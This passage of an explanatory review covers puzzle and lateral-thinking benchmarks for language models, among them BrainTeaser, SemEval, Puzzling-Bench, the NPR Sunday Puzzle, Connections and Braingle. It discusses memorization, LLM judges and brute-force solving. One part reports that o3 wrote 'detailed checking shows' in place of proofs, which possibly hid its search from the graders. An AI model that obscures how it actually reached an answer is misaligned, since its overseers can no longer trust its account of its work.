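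|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Humans | 90.7 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 88.9 |
| | GPT-4 | 94.2 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 77.5 |
| | ChatGPT | 60.8 | 59.3 | 67.9 | 39.7 |
| | RoBERTa-L | 43.5 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 20.1 |
| | Flan-T5 (11B) | 33.5 | 31.6 | 36.8 | 11.0 |
| | Random guessing | 25.5 | 24.9 | 22.8 | 1.4 |
| Word | Humans | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 49.4 |
| | ChatGPT | 56.1 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 29.3 |
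| | Flan-T5 (11B) | 42.7 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 20.1 |
| | RoBERTa-L | 19.5 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 6.1 |
| | Random guessing | 26.0 | 27.9 | 22.5 | 1.8 |

The human scores come from three people who each answered 102 questions. The percentages match a sample of 18 sentence groups and 16 word groups, so the difference between 90.7% and 94.4% is two answers out of 54.

In 2023, most models did best on the context reconstructions, the opposite of what memorization would produce. Jiang and colleagues think the new versions were often easier. The original puzzles are meant to mislead people, and the new versions lost some of that misdirection. The barber puzzle, for example, became one about a man who goes to a football team every day but never plays football. The answer is that he is a coach, which takes little lateral thinking to work out.

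Extra training on common sense mostly lowered scores on sentence puzzles. RoBERTa-L scored 43.4% on them overall. A version further trained on commonsense questions scored 39.1%, and one trained with CAR scored 10.9%, less than half of what random guessing would get. A score that low means that the model systematically chose wrong answers. This is good evidence that ordinary associations lead to the wrong answer on sentence puzzles, as intended. On word puzzles, where these associations matter less, CAR raised the score from 20.7% to 29.9%.

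### The SemEval competition

In January 2024 the benchmark became a task at SemEval, a yearly set of competitions in language understanding. The organizers released about 80% of the questions with answers for training and kept the rest for testing. They counted 182 participants, and the final leaderboards had 48 entries for sentence puzzles and 37 for word puzzles.

The best entry for sentence puzzles answered 98.3% of the test questions correctly and solved 95% of the groups. Two entries tied for first place on word puzzles, with 99.0% of questions and 96.9% of groups. All of these scores are above the human ones, but the test was small, with 120 sentence questions in 40 groups and 96 word questions in 32 groups. (The organizers' paper gives 120 for word puzzles too, but 96 fits the scores and appears in two entrants' papers.) With so many entries, a few were likely to do well partly by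 luck. The organizers also expected many tricks to appear in both the training and test questions.

The winner on sentence puzzles illustrates the second problem. It was a version of DeBERTa with under a billion parameters, trained further on the task. The same team's entry scored only 61.5% on word puzzles. A general ability to think laterally should carry over better, so the model had more likely learned the kinds of trick that recur in sentence puzzles. On word puzzles, the leading teams mostly prompted large models such as GPT-4 instead of training their own.

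The organizers concluded that context reconstructions of word puzzles were the hardest questions, and they named overfitting and memorization as risks. GPT-4's scores on the whole benchmark support this, at 64% on these questions and 81% on the original word puzzles. But four of the top ten entries on word puzzles answered every context reconstruction correctly.

Scores on the original puzzles alone can be misleading. In *uTeBC-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, Sadeghi, Abaskohi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) entered GPT-4 in the sentence task and reported a headline score of 97.5%, which covers only the 40 original puzzles. The model solved 87.5% of the semantic reconstructions and 82.5% of the context reconstructions, and it solved all three versions for only 75% of the puzzles.

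### Scores since 2024

BrainTeaser (2023) appears to have no published scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. The latest results seem to be in *Weak-eval-Strong* (October 2024). Llama 3 70B scored 87.8% on sentence puzzles and 71.2% on word puzzles, and solved 75.7% and 49.2% of the groups. These percentages are consistent with the number of puzzles in SemEval's training split, so they probably don't cover the whole benchmark. Adding five questions and answers from a single unrelated puzzle to the prompt raised the model's scores to 91.5% and 79.5%.

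Researchers have tested newer models on similar puzzles. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions that people should find easy, such as whether to walk or drive a rental car to the return lot. In March 2026, the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%. On a harder, free-form set of 255 puzzles from Puzzling-Bench, GPT-6.1 scored 74.8%. Neither result can replace a score on BrainTeaser (2023), but a current model would probably do at least as well as GPT-4 did on BrainTeaser's sentence puzzles, which would leave little room to tell the leading models apart.

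### Do the options give the answer away?

A multiple-choice question includes the answer among its options, and thinking of the answer may be the hardest part of a lateral puzzle. Someone who would never have thought of a horse named Wednesday can still recognize it as the only option that fits.

Panagiotopoulos, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, give the example "What is the capital in France?" The question seems to be about Paris until the options F, E and A show that it is about a capital letter. The team also trained models to judge each option without seeing the others. With this training, one version of DeBERTa fell from 76.7% to 64.2% on sentence puzzles and from 66.6% to 29.2% on word puzzles. Some of this drop may come from the training itself, because most options were wrong and a model could learn to reject nearly everything. Another model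 trained this way scored zero on the word puzzles. Even so, the much larger drop on word puzzles makes sense if the options show the solver what kind of answer to look for.

A model can also choose the right option without understanding it. In one puzzle, a dog on a six-meter rope reaches a bone seven meters away because the other end of the rope isn't tied to anything. A Mistral model picked this answer, but its explanation was that the dog couldn't reach the bone unless someone untied the rope.

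Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the multiple-choice format makes the task easier and allows right answers for wrong reasons. They chose it because open answers are hard to mark, and they ran a small study to show this. People and ChatGPT wrote their own answers to 30 context reconstructions, and three experts scored them from 0 to 5. People averaged 2.64 and ChatGPT 2.62, although people had been far ahead on the multiple-choice version.

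This near-tie doesn't show that ChatGPT was as good as people. People gave no answer 18% of the time, which scored 0, while ChatGPT tended to write something meaningless, which could earn a point. The answers people did give averaged about 3.2. A sensible answer that differed from the key could also earn at most 4 points. The study does show that the puzzles were much harder for both people and ChatGPT without answer options, so a high score on BrainTeaser (2023) is better evidence that a model can recognize a lateral solution than that it can come up with one.

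Other researchers have dropped the multiple-choice options and let the model ask questions instead. In *LatEval*, released in August 2023, a model reads an incomplete story, questions a host who knows the full story, and then explains what happened. Four months later, Jiang and colleagues' conference paper on BrainTeaser (2023) called it the first lateral-thinking benchmark. *Weak-eval-Strong* uses a game similar to LatEval's, with 975 stories and up to 15 rounds of questions. GPT-4 solved 71% of the easy stories but only 17% of the hard ones. These puzzles are different from BrainTeaser's and longer, so the format can't explain the whole gap between these results and GPT-4's scores on BrainTeaser.

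### Do the variants rule out memorization?

The original puzzles had been on public websites, and models had clearly memorized some of them. In one, a dog crosses a river without getting wet, because the river is frozen. The models Jiang and colleagues examined answered the original and its rewording correctly. When the puzzle was about a man who had to cross a river, they answered that he had jumped half a mile.

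GPT-4's accuracy fell by 9 points on sentence puzzles and 17 points on word puzzles from the originals to the context reconstructions, while people did no worse. This is what one would expect if GPT-4 remembered some of the originals, although the human sample is small. The variants were therefore a useful check for memorization in 2024, but they are a weaker one now because the competition's organizers released all the questions and answers when it ended, and newer models may have trained on the variants too.

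Even with the variants, a model that looks for a trick in anything resembling a riddle will do well, whether or not it can tell when a trick is needed. Nearly every question has a trick, and the instructions for both people and ChatGPT described the questions as brain teasers.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested this by removing the trick. In one of their puzzles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Monday, which is perfectly ordinary. They gave 30 riddles and 30 such trick-free twins to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and to 100 people:

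| | Real riddles | Trick-free twins |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' mistakes on the twins came from inventing a trick. Models also did worse on the twins of riddles they had memorized more fully. The researchers didn't use any model's extended reasoning mode, so a model with time to check its first idea might do better, though Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the twins correctly without it. Still, the results show that success on riddles doesn't prove that a model chooses between literal and lateral thinking according to the question.

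### How much of the benchmark did people write?

BrainTeaser (2023) counts as a human-written puzzle set because people wrote all 373 original puzzles, but these make up only a third of its questions. A rephrasing tool produced the first version of another third, GPT-4 drafted the rest, and COMET suggested many of the wrong options. Human annotators then revised all of the machine-generated material.

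*The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), a study of riddles in Indian languages, extends the idea by using language models to write context reconstructions that follow the logical pattern of an existing riddle. This makes new puzzles easy to produce, but a rewritten riddle may lose the false assumption that made the original hard, as in the football coach example.

For both sentence and word puzzles, GPT-4 scored lowest on the context reconstructions, which it had drafted itself. Its scores therefore show no sign that drafting the puzzles gave it an advantage.

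## How well do models solve puzzles that people wrote for one another?

Current models solve most of the puzzles that hobbyists write for one another, but a much smaller share than they solve in ZebraLogic. Puzzling-Bench tested nine models on 255 such puzzles in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of them, and the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved 28.3%. The models did worst on ciphers and on puzzles that hide information in their presentation. The benchmark also shows how much scores on free-form puzzles depend on the wording of the answer key and on how missing answers are scored.

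### An answer key from a hobbyists' website

People who post puzzles on Puzzling Stack Exchange almost always know the solution already. Other users compete to find it, and the poster then marks the correct answer as accepted. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat acceptance as evidence that an answer is right. One of them, who knows the site well, estimates that about 99% of accepted answers are correct, but this figure wasn't measured. Acceptance is weaker evidence on most question-and-answer sites, where people ask because they don't know the answer and accept the one that satisfies them.

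The site's archive for May 2014 to June 2026 contains 30,526 questions. The researchers dropped 2,694 that moderators had closed, 4,054 that had no accepted answer, and one whose accepted answer was missing from the archive, which left 23,777 puzzles. The puzzles without an accepted answer probably include some that nobody solved, so dropping them may have removed some of the hardest ones.

Running the best models on the whole archive would be expensive, so the main results come from a sample of 255 puzzles. The sample includes only puzzles without images whose answers are at most 100 characters long, which excludes most long proofs and completed grids. Sharma and colleagues drew 200 at random and added every eligible puzzle posted since 1 May 2026. Puzzles posted since then make up 22% of the sample but only 1% of the archive.

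They also ran three cheaper or older models on parts of the full text-only set. Claude Sonnet 5 scored almost the same as on the sample, and Haiku 4.5 scored within 4 points of its sample result. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11 points lower on the 197 puzzles it completed, so the sample may be somewhat easier than the archive for stronger models.

### Marking free-form answers

Each model had to end its reply with a line containing only its answer. The LLM judge received only the answers that the program had not matched exactly to a short reference answer.

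The riddle "End of every race, Who am I?", whose reference answer is "letter E", shows why the judge was necessary. The program accepted Claude Opus 5.5's "The letter E" but not GPT-6.1's "E", which only the judge could accept. Exact matching found 45% to 60% of the answers that finally counted as correct, depending on the model. Without the judge, the nine scores would have ranged from 16.9% to 42.8%.

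The main judge was Opus 4.8, which was also one of the models tested. It received the puzzle, the short reference answer, the full accepted answer and the model's answer, with instructions to reject hedged answers and require every part of a multi-part answer. To check its verdicts, Sharma and colleagues had Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mark the same answers. Each pair of judges agreed on 95% to 97% of verdicts, no model's score changed by more than 1.6 points, and no judge favored its own company's models by as much as a point. These comparisons can't reveal mistakes that all three judges share.

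People on the site usually hide solutions in "spoiler" blocks, which readers click to reveal, so the researchers first used the opening block of each accepted answer as the reference answer. When an answer had several blocks, the first contained a step in the reasoning instead of the solution about 10% of the time. In one case, the first block contained a remark about a Bacon cipher, a code that spells out letters with As and Bs, and the solution, "TRON", came three blocks later.

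The researchers then had Opus 4.8 read each full answer and extract the solution, without showing it any model's answers. A person checked 50 of these extracts and found 46 correct. Two contained unnecessary explanation, and the reviewer couldn't verify the other two. The spoiler method had given a wrong reference for five of the same 50 puzzles.

Better references lowered GPT-6.1's score from 76.0% to 74.8% and Opus 5.5's from 68.9% to 66.1%, because the incomplete ones had let the judge accept partial answers to puzzles with several parts. Opus 5.5's 2.8-point drop was larger than any change from switching between strong judges, but a poor judge can distort scores much more. As judges of answers from a group of open models, Llama-3.1-8B was 14 points more lenient than Opus 4.8, and Qwen3-14B was 8 points stricter.

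Even a perfect judge would mark some good answers wrong, because the benchmark doesn't yet give credit for valid alternatives to the accepted answer. The researcher who knows the site estimates that about 5% of its puzzles have more than one valid answer, which would be about 13 in the sample. Askers can accept only one, though they often confirm others in the comments.

### Results on 255 puzzles

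In the table below, the 95% interval shows how much a score might vary with a different selection of puzzles. "Missing" counts the puzzles for which a model returned no usable answer because of a timeout or technical error. The official scores exclude these puzzles, while the last column counts them as wrong.

| Model | Score (%) | 95% interval | Setup | Missing | Missing counted as wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
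| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.8 | 69.2–79.6 | A | 5 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.1 | 60.6–71.7 | A | 1 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.9 | 56.9–69.0 | B | 23 | 57.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.7 | 54.1–67.2 | A | 26 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0 | 53.7–65.9 | A | 0 | 60.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 51.1 | 44.7–57.4 | A | 20 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.8 | 43.9–56.1 | B | 16 | 46.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.8 | 42.0–53.7 | A | 0 | 47.8 |
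| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.3 | 22.8–33.5 | B | 1 | 28.2 |

Counting missing answers as wrong changes the ranking considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol moves from fifth place to third, and Sonnet 5.5 overtakes both Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.

Leaving out missing answers can inflate a model's score, because models tend to run out of time on puzzles that are hard for them. Each call had a limit of 600 seconds. When Sharma and colleagues reran some of the puzzles with missing answers and recovered 26 answers from Grok 4.7, its score fell from 55.0% to 50.6%, which implies that only about four of the 26 were correct. Kimi K3's score fell from 65.0% to 62.9% after 12 answers were recovered. However, counting every missing answer as wrong would penalize models for technical faults.

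The two setups also make some comparisons unreliable. The researchers ran three Claude models earlier, through different software (setup B) and with no limit on reasoning. In setup A, every model with adjustable reasoning effort ran at medium. Sonnet 5.5 scored no better than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but it wrote only about 1,500 tokens per puzzle, compared with Sonnet 5's 8,000 or so. The scores therefore don't show whether the newer model is better at puzzles when both can reason for equally long. More output didn't always go with a higher score, though, since GPT-6.1 came first and also averaged about 1,500 tokens.

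GPT-6.1 leads Opus 5.5 by almost 9 points, but this lead is less secure than it looks. On the 193 puzzles that all nine models answered, GPT-6.1 solved 148 and Opus 5.5 solved 139. GPT-6.1 solved 21 that Opus 5.5 missed and missed 12 that Opus 5.5 solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in six.

### Which genres are hard?

The site's users label puzzles with tags, and a puzzle can have several. The table gives the percentage solved for six of the most common tags.

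| Tag | Puzzles | GPT-6.1 Sol | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riddle | 89 | 84.3 | 67.4 | 66.3 | 50.6 | 29.2 |
| Wordplay | 44 | 85.7 | 61.4 | 54.1 | 36.4 | 15.9 |
| Mathematics | 48 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 68.4 | 85.0 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| Cipher | 15 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Enigmatic puzzle | 32 | 55.2 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 21.9 | 15.6 |

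The tag "enigmatic puzzle" roughly means that the solver must work out what the question is. Of the twelve most common tags, it was among the two hardest for every model. Ciphers were among the three hardest for every model except GPT-5.6 Sol. They may have been hard partly because the models had no tools and had to decode everything in text, whereas a person could try out a cipher with a short program.

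Logical deduction was the easiest or second-easiest tag for all five Claude models and Kimi K3. Even Haiku 4.5, which solved fewer than a third of all the puzzles, solved 60% of the ones with this tag. Eight of the nine models did better on riddles than on the whole sample, but usually by only a few points.

GPT-6.1's pattern of scores across puzzle types differed from that of most other models. It scored far higher than Opus 5.5 on wordplay and riddles, but lower on logical deduction and slightly lower on mathematics. The sample has more than four times as many riddles as deduction puzzles, so GPT-6.1's overall lead partly reflects the kinds of puzzles people like to post on this site. However, the deduction scores are based on about 20 puzzles per model, and the researcher familiar with the site thinks only about 80% of the tags are accurate.

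One puzzle from the sample shows the kind of wordplay that GPT-6.1 handled better. The solver must find a word whose beginning is a limit, whose ending is unlit and whose middle is finished, although the thing itself has no finish. The answer is "infinite", presumably because it begins with "inf", a mathematical abbreviation for a kind of lower limit, ends with "nite", for night, and has "fini", French for finished, in the middle. Only GPT-6.1 solved it. Opus 5.5 answered "unlimited", which has nearly the right meaning but doesn't fit the clues about the parts of the word.

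Puzzles from organized puzzle hunts are harder still. In these events, teams often have to work out what the task is before they can find an answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, describes a set called EnigmaEval, whose harder half comes from events such as the MIT Mystery Hunt. In mid-2026, leading models still scored near zero on that half. EnigmaEval's puzzles are also long and often visual, so having to work out the task is only one possible reason for the low scores.

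### Hints and images

One in five puzzles in the archive comes with hints from the asker, and the main test included them. Sharma and colleagues retested the two best models without the hints on the 40 sample puzzles that had them. Opus 5.5 dropped from 20 correct to 14, and GPT-6.1 dropped from 21 to 17 on the 38 puzzles it answered both times.

Almost all of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints, where GPT-6.1 dropped from 11 to 7 correct out of 17 and Opus 5.5 dropped from 9 to 4 out of 19. A single hint made hardly any difference. The samples are small, and a model's answers vary from run to run. On the puzzles without hints, where the prompt was the same both times, 9 to 13 verdicts changed in each direction, although total accuracy stayed within 1.4 points. Still, both models got worse, which suggests that several hints help a model as the asker intended.

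Both models did much worse on puzzles with hints than on those without, even though they were given the hints. GPT-6.1 solved 55% of the puzzles with hints and 79% of the others. Askers may tend to add hints when a puzzle is hard or when other users are stuck.

A third of the archive's puzzles have images in the question, and the main sample leaves these out. In a separate pilot, Sharma and colleagues gave 100 of them to the same two models with and without the images. GPT-6.1 solved 64.5% with the images and 28.1% without them, while Opus 5.5 solved 54.5% with them and 31.6% without. On the puzzles that each model answered both times, the images raised GPT-6.1's score by 35 percentage points and Opus 5.5's by 24.

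Scores of around 30% without the image seem surprisingly high, but the text of some puzzles probably contains everything a solver needs. Opus 5.5 solved 63.6% of the geometry puzzles both with and without the image. Sharma and colleagues reject the explanation that the models remembered the answers, because GPT-6.1, without images, solved 31.6% of the puzzles posted after its training cutoff and 25.5% of the older ones. This is only weak evidence against memorization, since there were only about 20 new puzzles.

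### Do models do worse on new puzzles?

Every model scored 6 to 24 points lower on puzzles posted in May and June 2026 than on those posted in 2020 or earlier. The training data for six of the models ended before May 2026, so it can't include the new puzzles. For the other three, the companies give a cutoff in June 2026.

| Model | Training cutoff | 2020 or earlier (%) | May–June 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
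| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before May 2026 | 63.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before May 2026 | 61.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Before May 2026 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Before May 2026 | 29.6 | 19.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Before May 2026 | 63.6 | 53.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Before May 2026 | 54.9 | 36.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.7 | 60.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 49.7 | 33.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 56.5 | 32.0 |

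Models could have done worse on the newer puzzles because they had memorized some of the older ones or because the newer ones are harder, and Sharma and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations. There are only 56 new puzzles, and the uncertainty in each drop is about 8 points. Only Grok 4.7, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 dropped by about twice that or more, and two of those three models may have trained on some of the new puzzles.

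Comparing the two groups of models supports the second explanation, at least in part. Scores fell by about 11 points on average for the six models that can't have seen the new puzzles, and by about 15 for the three that may have seen some. If memorization were the main cause, the six should have had the larger drop. But the groups are small and contain different models, and puzzles posted just before a model's training cutoff may hardly appear in its training data.

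Results for older puzzles don't settle the question either. Six of the nine models did better on the middle group, only 36 puzzles from 2021 to April 2026, than on older ones. Memorization might instead produce a steady decline from old puzzles to recent ones, because older puzzles have had more time to spread across the web. In Sonnet 5's larger run, accuracy was 52.6% on 749 puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 43.1% on 130 from 2021 to 2024. All of these puzzles were posted before its cutoff, so newer puzzles can be harder for a model even when it could have seen both groups, though it may have seen more copies of the older ones.

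### Do the models fail on the same puzzles?

Models tended to fail on the same puzzles. Of the 193 puzzles that all nine models answered, Opus 5.5 failed 28%, but it failed 73% of the ones that GPT-6.1 failed. About a quarter of the puzzles (50) were solved by all nine models.

Yet the models together solved 176 of them, or 91%, counting a puzzle as solved if any model got it right. Like GPT-4o's pass@128 score on ZebraLogic, this figure assumes an oracle that picks the right answer. In one way it is a fairer comparison with the website, where many people try each puzzle and only one has to succeed.

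Sharma and colleagues also looked at which models complement each other. Of the puzzles that GPT-6.1 missed, Opus 4.8 solved 18, more than any other model, and the newer Opus 5.5 solved 12. GPT-6.1 itself solved 148. Part of the gain from adding another model probably comes from having a second try. When the researchers ran the same model twice on the puzzles without hints, roughly ten of its wrong answers became right, so a second run of GPT-6.1 might add almost as many puzzles as Opus 5.5 does.

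No model solved the remaining 17 puzzles. Eight of these puzzles have at least one of the tags "cipher", "cryptic clues", "enigmatic puzzle" and "steganography". Three involve steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Five have the "mathematics" tag, including puzzles on number theory and combinatorics. Only three are riddles, although riddles make up 75 of the 193 puzzles.

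Some of the 17 may be poor puzzles rather than especially hard ones. One riddle describes something that is gone before you know it, yet goes on and on. The accepted answer is "pi", a pun on "pie". GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5 answered "time", which seems to fit about as well. If roughly 5% of the puzzles have several valid answers and 1% have a wrong accepted answer, a perfect solver might still lose a few points.

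### A weekly radio puzzle

Puzzling-Bench covers many genres, but other researchers have built sets of human-written puzzles from a single source. One such source is the Sunday Puzzle on the American radio network NPR, which gives listeners a new challenge each week and several days to solve it. In one challenge, the solver has to find a seven-letter food that turns into two synonyms when its first letter moves to fifth place. The answer is "brisket", which becomes "risk" and "bet".

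Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025), in *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, collected 594 of these challenges from thirteen years of transcripts. They wanted puzzles that are hard to solve but easy for anyone to check. They added missing context, such as the year a question referred to, and removed puzzles with many valid answers, including one for which listeners had sent in 1,500 correct solutions. Removing these puzzles avoids some of the trouble Puzzling-Bench has with alternative answers.

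Their marking is also simpler. A program checks that the model's reply contains every phrase in the reference answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This requires no judge, but a model could get credit for mentioning the right answer among several others.

OpenAI's o1 led with 61% in early 2025, followed by o3-mini with 48% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 45%. Without extended thinking, Claude scored 18%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36%, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. Companies train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming, so these gains show that the training also helps with wordplay. The scores are now old and are a poor guide to how the latest models would do.

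R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 of the challenges, then often gave an answer it had already found to be wrong. Asked for an eight-letter, three-syllable word with an "i" in every syllable but no "i" sound, it answered "queueing" and wrote that this was a stretch. About 500 listeners had sent in the correct answer, "daiquiri".

R1 was much better at recognizing correct answers than at finding them. Wu and colleagues took 69 challenges that o1 had solved but R1 never had, and showed R1 a right answer next to a wrong one. R1 chose the right answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so its main difficulty was finding candidate answers.

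The models had quite likely trained on the show's transcripts. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between challenges from before and after December 2024. But the show has only one new challenge a week, so the later group was too small to rule out memorization. The later *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) also had too few new NPR puzzles to use, so its researchers wrote 39 in the same style and kept the 19 that were clear and hard enough.

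### The New York Times game Connections

In Connections, a daily game from the *New York Times*, players sort 16 words into four groups of four. Each group has a hidden theme, and the puzzle's editor includes words that seem to belong to more than one group. Past games come with their solutions, so benchmark builders only need to collect them, and a program can mark a model's answers by comparing the groups.

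*Missed Connections* (2024) was an early attempt to test language models on the New York Times game Connections, and found that GPT models solved it with "moderate reliability". *Connecting the Dots* (Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) then tested models and people on 438 games. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully solved only 18%, and both novice and expert players did better. In *NYT-Connections* (December 2024), GPT-4 was still almost 30% behind people.

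Reasoning models improved on these results within months. A public benchmark of Connections games was close to saturation by February 2025, when o1 scored 90.7, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The benchmark's maker responded by adding extra trick words, which made the puzzles harder.

In June 2026, The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, reported a score of 92.7 for GLM-5.2, the highest on a Connections list for "older models". Newer models may well have done better. Scores since 2025 may not follow the same rules as the 18% from 2024, which counted only complete solutions, but different rules alone are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

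## Do models solve brain teasers by insight or by search?

Models do both, and the strongest ones write fewer solutions that rely on search. On hard math puzzles from the website Braingle, OpenAI's o3 used brute force in 13% of its solutions in 2025, about as often as the site's human-written solutions did, while DeepSeek-V3 used it in 41%. However, a language model judged which solutions used brute force by reading the finished text, which can leave out a lot of trial and error. Studies from 2026 found that models often answer generated puzzles as if they had searched in a fixed order, and that they rarely change approach partway through.

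### Puzzles with a long route and a short one

Braingle's users rate its puzzles for difficulty. Han and colleagues took the 250 hardest math puzzles and the 250 hardest logic puzzles and had students from a college math club check them. The students removed ambiguous puzzles, leaving 242 in math and 236 in logic, and wrote hints for puzzles that had none. The published scores fit totals of about 250 per category, so they probably still include the removed puzzles.

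Many of these puzzles have both a long solution and a short one. In one, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, up to a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have equal amounts, but if Sandy gave Sue the same sum, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount. o3 derived from the two hypothetical transfers that the ratio of Sue's amount to Sandy's is 7 to 5. It then wrote that a "direct check" gives $538,461 for Sue and $384,615 for Sandy.

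When the prompt ruled out brute force, o3 turned the moving digit into algebra. Suppose Sue's amount has n digits, with d as the first digit and R as the number formed by the rest. Sue then has d × 10<sup>n−1</sup> + R dollars, and Sandy has 10R + d. Putting these into the 7-to-5 ratio gives:

65R = d(5 × 10<sup>n−1</sup> − 7)

The right side must be divisible by 65, which is 5 × 13. The part in brackets is never divisible by 5, so d must be 5. For amounts of up to six digits, that part is divisible by 13 only when n is 6. This gives R = 38,461 without the need to test thousands of amounts.

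Han and colleagues define a brute-force solution as one that works through the possibilities until something fits. Typical signs are computer code, guess-and-check, and calculations no person could feasibly do. A creative solution uses an insight to reframe the problem or shorten the work. They also divide solutions into creative and routine steps. A creative step is an idea that makes the problem much easier, such as the algebra for the moving digit. A routine step ("rudimentary" in the paper) is an ordinary calculation or a round of trial and error.

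### How often did models use brute force?

The table gives 2025 results for a plain prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. o3 judged whether the answers were correct and whether the solutions used brute force. The last three models are smaller ones that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

| Solver | Math: solved (%) | Math: brute force (%) | Logic: solved (%) | Logic: brute force (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
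| o3 | 79.6 | 13.0 | 68.4 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8 | 20.0 | 44.6 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 24.1 | 49.2 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.0 | 40.8 | 37.8 | 38.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 42.4 | 33.6 | 24.4 | 30.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 41.2 | 37.6 | 22.0 | 37.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 17.2 | 36.4 | 4.0 | 22.8 |
| Human solutions on Braingle | – | 13.2 | – | 10.0 |

Han and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models use less brute force. The three most accurate models do have the lowest rates of brute force, but DeepSeek-V3 has the highest in both categories, although it is far larger and more accurate than the three distilled models. Training for long reasoning may matter more than size. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, used brute force about half as often as V3. However, R1 often returned only a final answer, and a judge can't detect brute force without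 seeing the working.

o3's overall rate on math was the same as the human one, but on different puzzles. Only o3 used brute force on 9.5% of the puzzles, only the human solution did on 7.5%, and both did on 3.5%. These percentages fit about 200 solutions, not 250, because Han and colleagues left out empty responses and o3 gave no answer to some of the hardest puzzles.

The rate also varied with the kind of logic puzzle. o3 used brute force most on puzzles that depend on words and their meanings (58%) and those in which some statements are false (50%), but never on those about putting people in order. A false-statement puzzle can have few enough possibilities to test them all. In one, each of three students takes three of four school subjects, so there are 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 arrangements to try.

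### Hints, stricter instructions and plainer wording

A stricter prompt included a warning that brute force and unjustified steps would earn no credit. On math, o3's brute-force rate fell from 13.0% to 6.3%, while its accuracy stayed at 79.6%. On logic, its brute-force rate fell from 17.9% to 12.9%, and its accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The prompt had little effect on weaker models. The distilled Llama model's brute-force rate on math, for example, fell by less than a percentage point.

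It isn't clear whether o3 found better solutions or just described its search less openly. Han and colleagues noticed that it often wrote phrases such as "detailed checking shows" where a proof should have been. When they banned such phrases and asked it to rule out every alternative explicitly, o3 sometimes enumerated more.

Hints helped most models a little. R1's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.4% on math and from 44.6% to 49.4% on logic. o3 gained about 3 points on math and 2 on logic.

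Han and colleagues also tested whether the stories made the puzzles harder for models. They had o3 rewrite 30 hard math puzzles in the concise style of a competition problem. The rewrites were equivalent to the originals in 24 cases, and the researchers corrected small omissions in the other six. All three models they tested did slightly better on the rewritten puzzles. With only 30 puzzles, each one counts for more than 3 percentage points, so a slight gain could easily be chance.

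The paper's text and tables are inconsistent in several places. For o3 on math with a hint and the stricter prompt, the text gives 88.8% and the table gives 81.2%. With more help, DeepSeek-V3's brute-force rate on arithmetic puzzles drops from 85% to 40% in the text, but only to 80% in the table. The conclusion describes discouraging brute force as having "minimal benefit", but in the tables o3's brute-force rate on math halved. This section uses the tables' figures.

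### How reliable are o3's labels?

o3 graded every model's solutions, including its own. For each model, Han and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts on correctness by hand and agreed with all of them. That makes at least 140 verdicts across the seven models, so o3 was probably a good judge of answers. But 20 per model are too few to reveal a small bias toward its own solutions, and the paper describes no similar check of the brute-force labels.

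How steps are labeled depends heavily on which model judges them. o3 and R1 both analyzed the human solutions to 28 of the hardest math puzzles, and both counted an average of 7.8 steps per solution. o3 labeled an average of 2.1 steps as creative, while R1 labeled 3.9. In one solution, R1 labeled the step that stated the final answer as creative.

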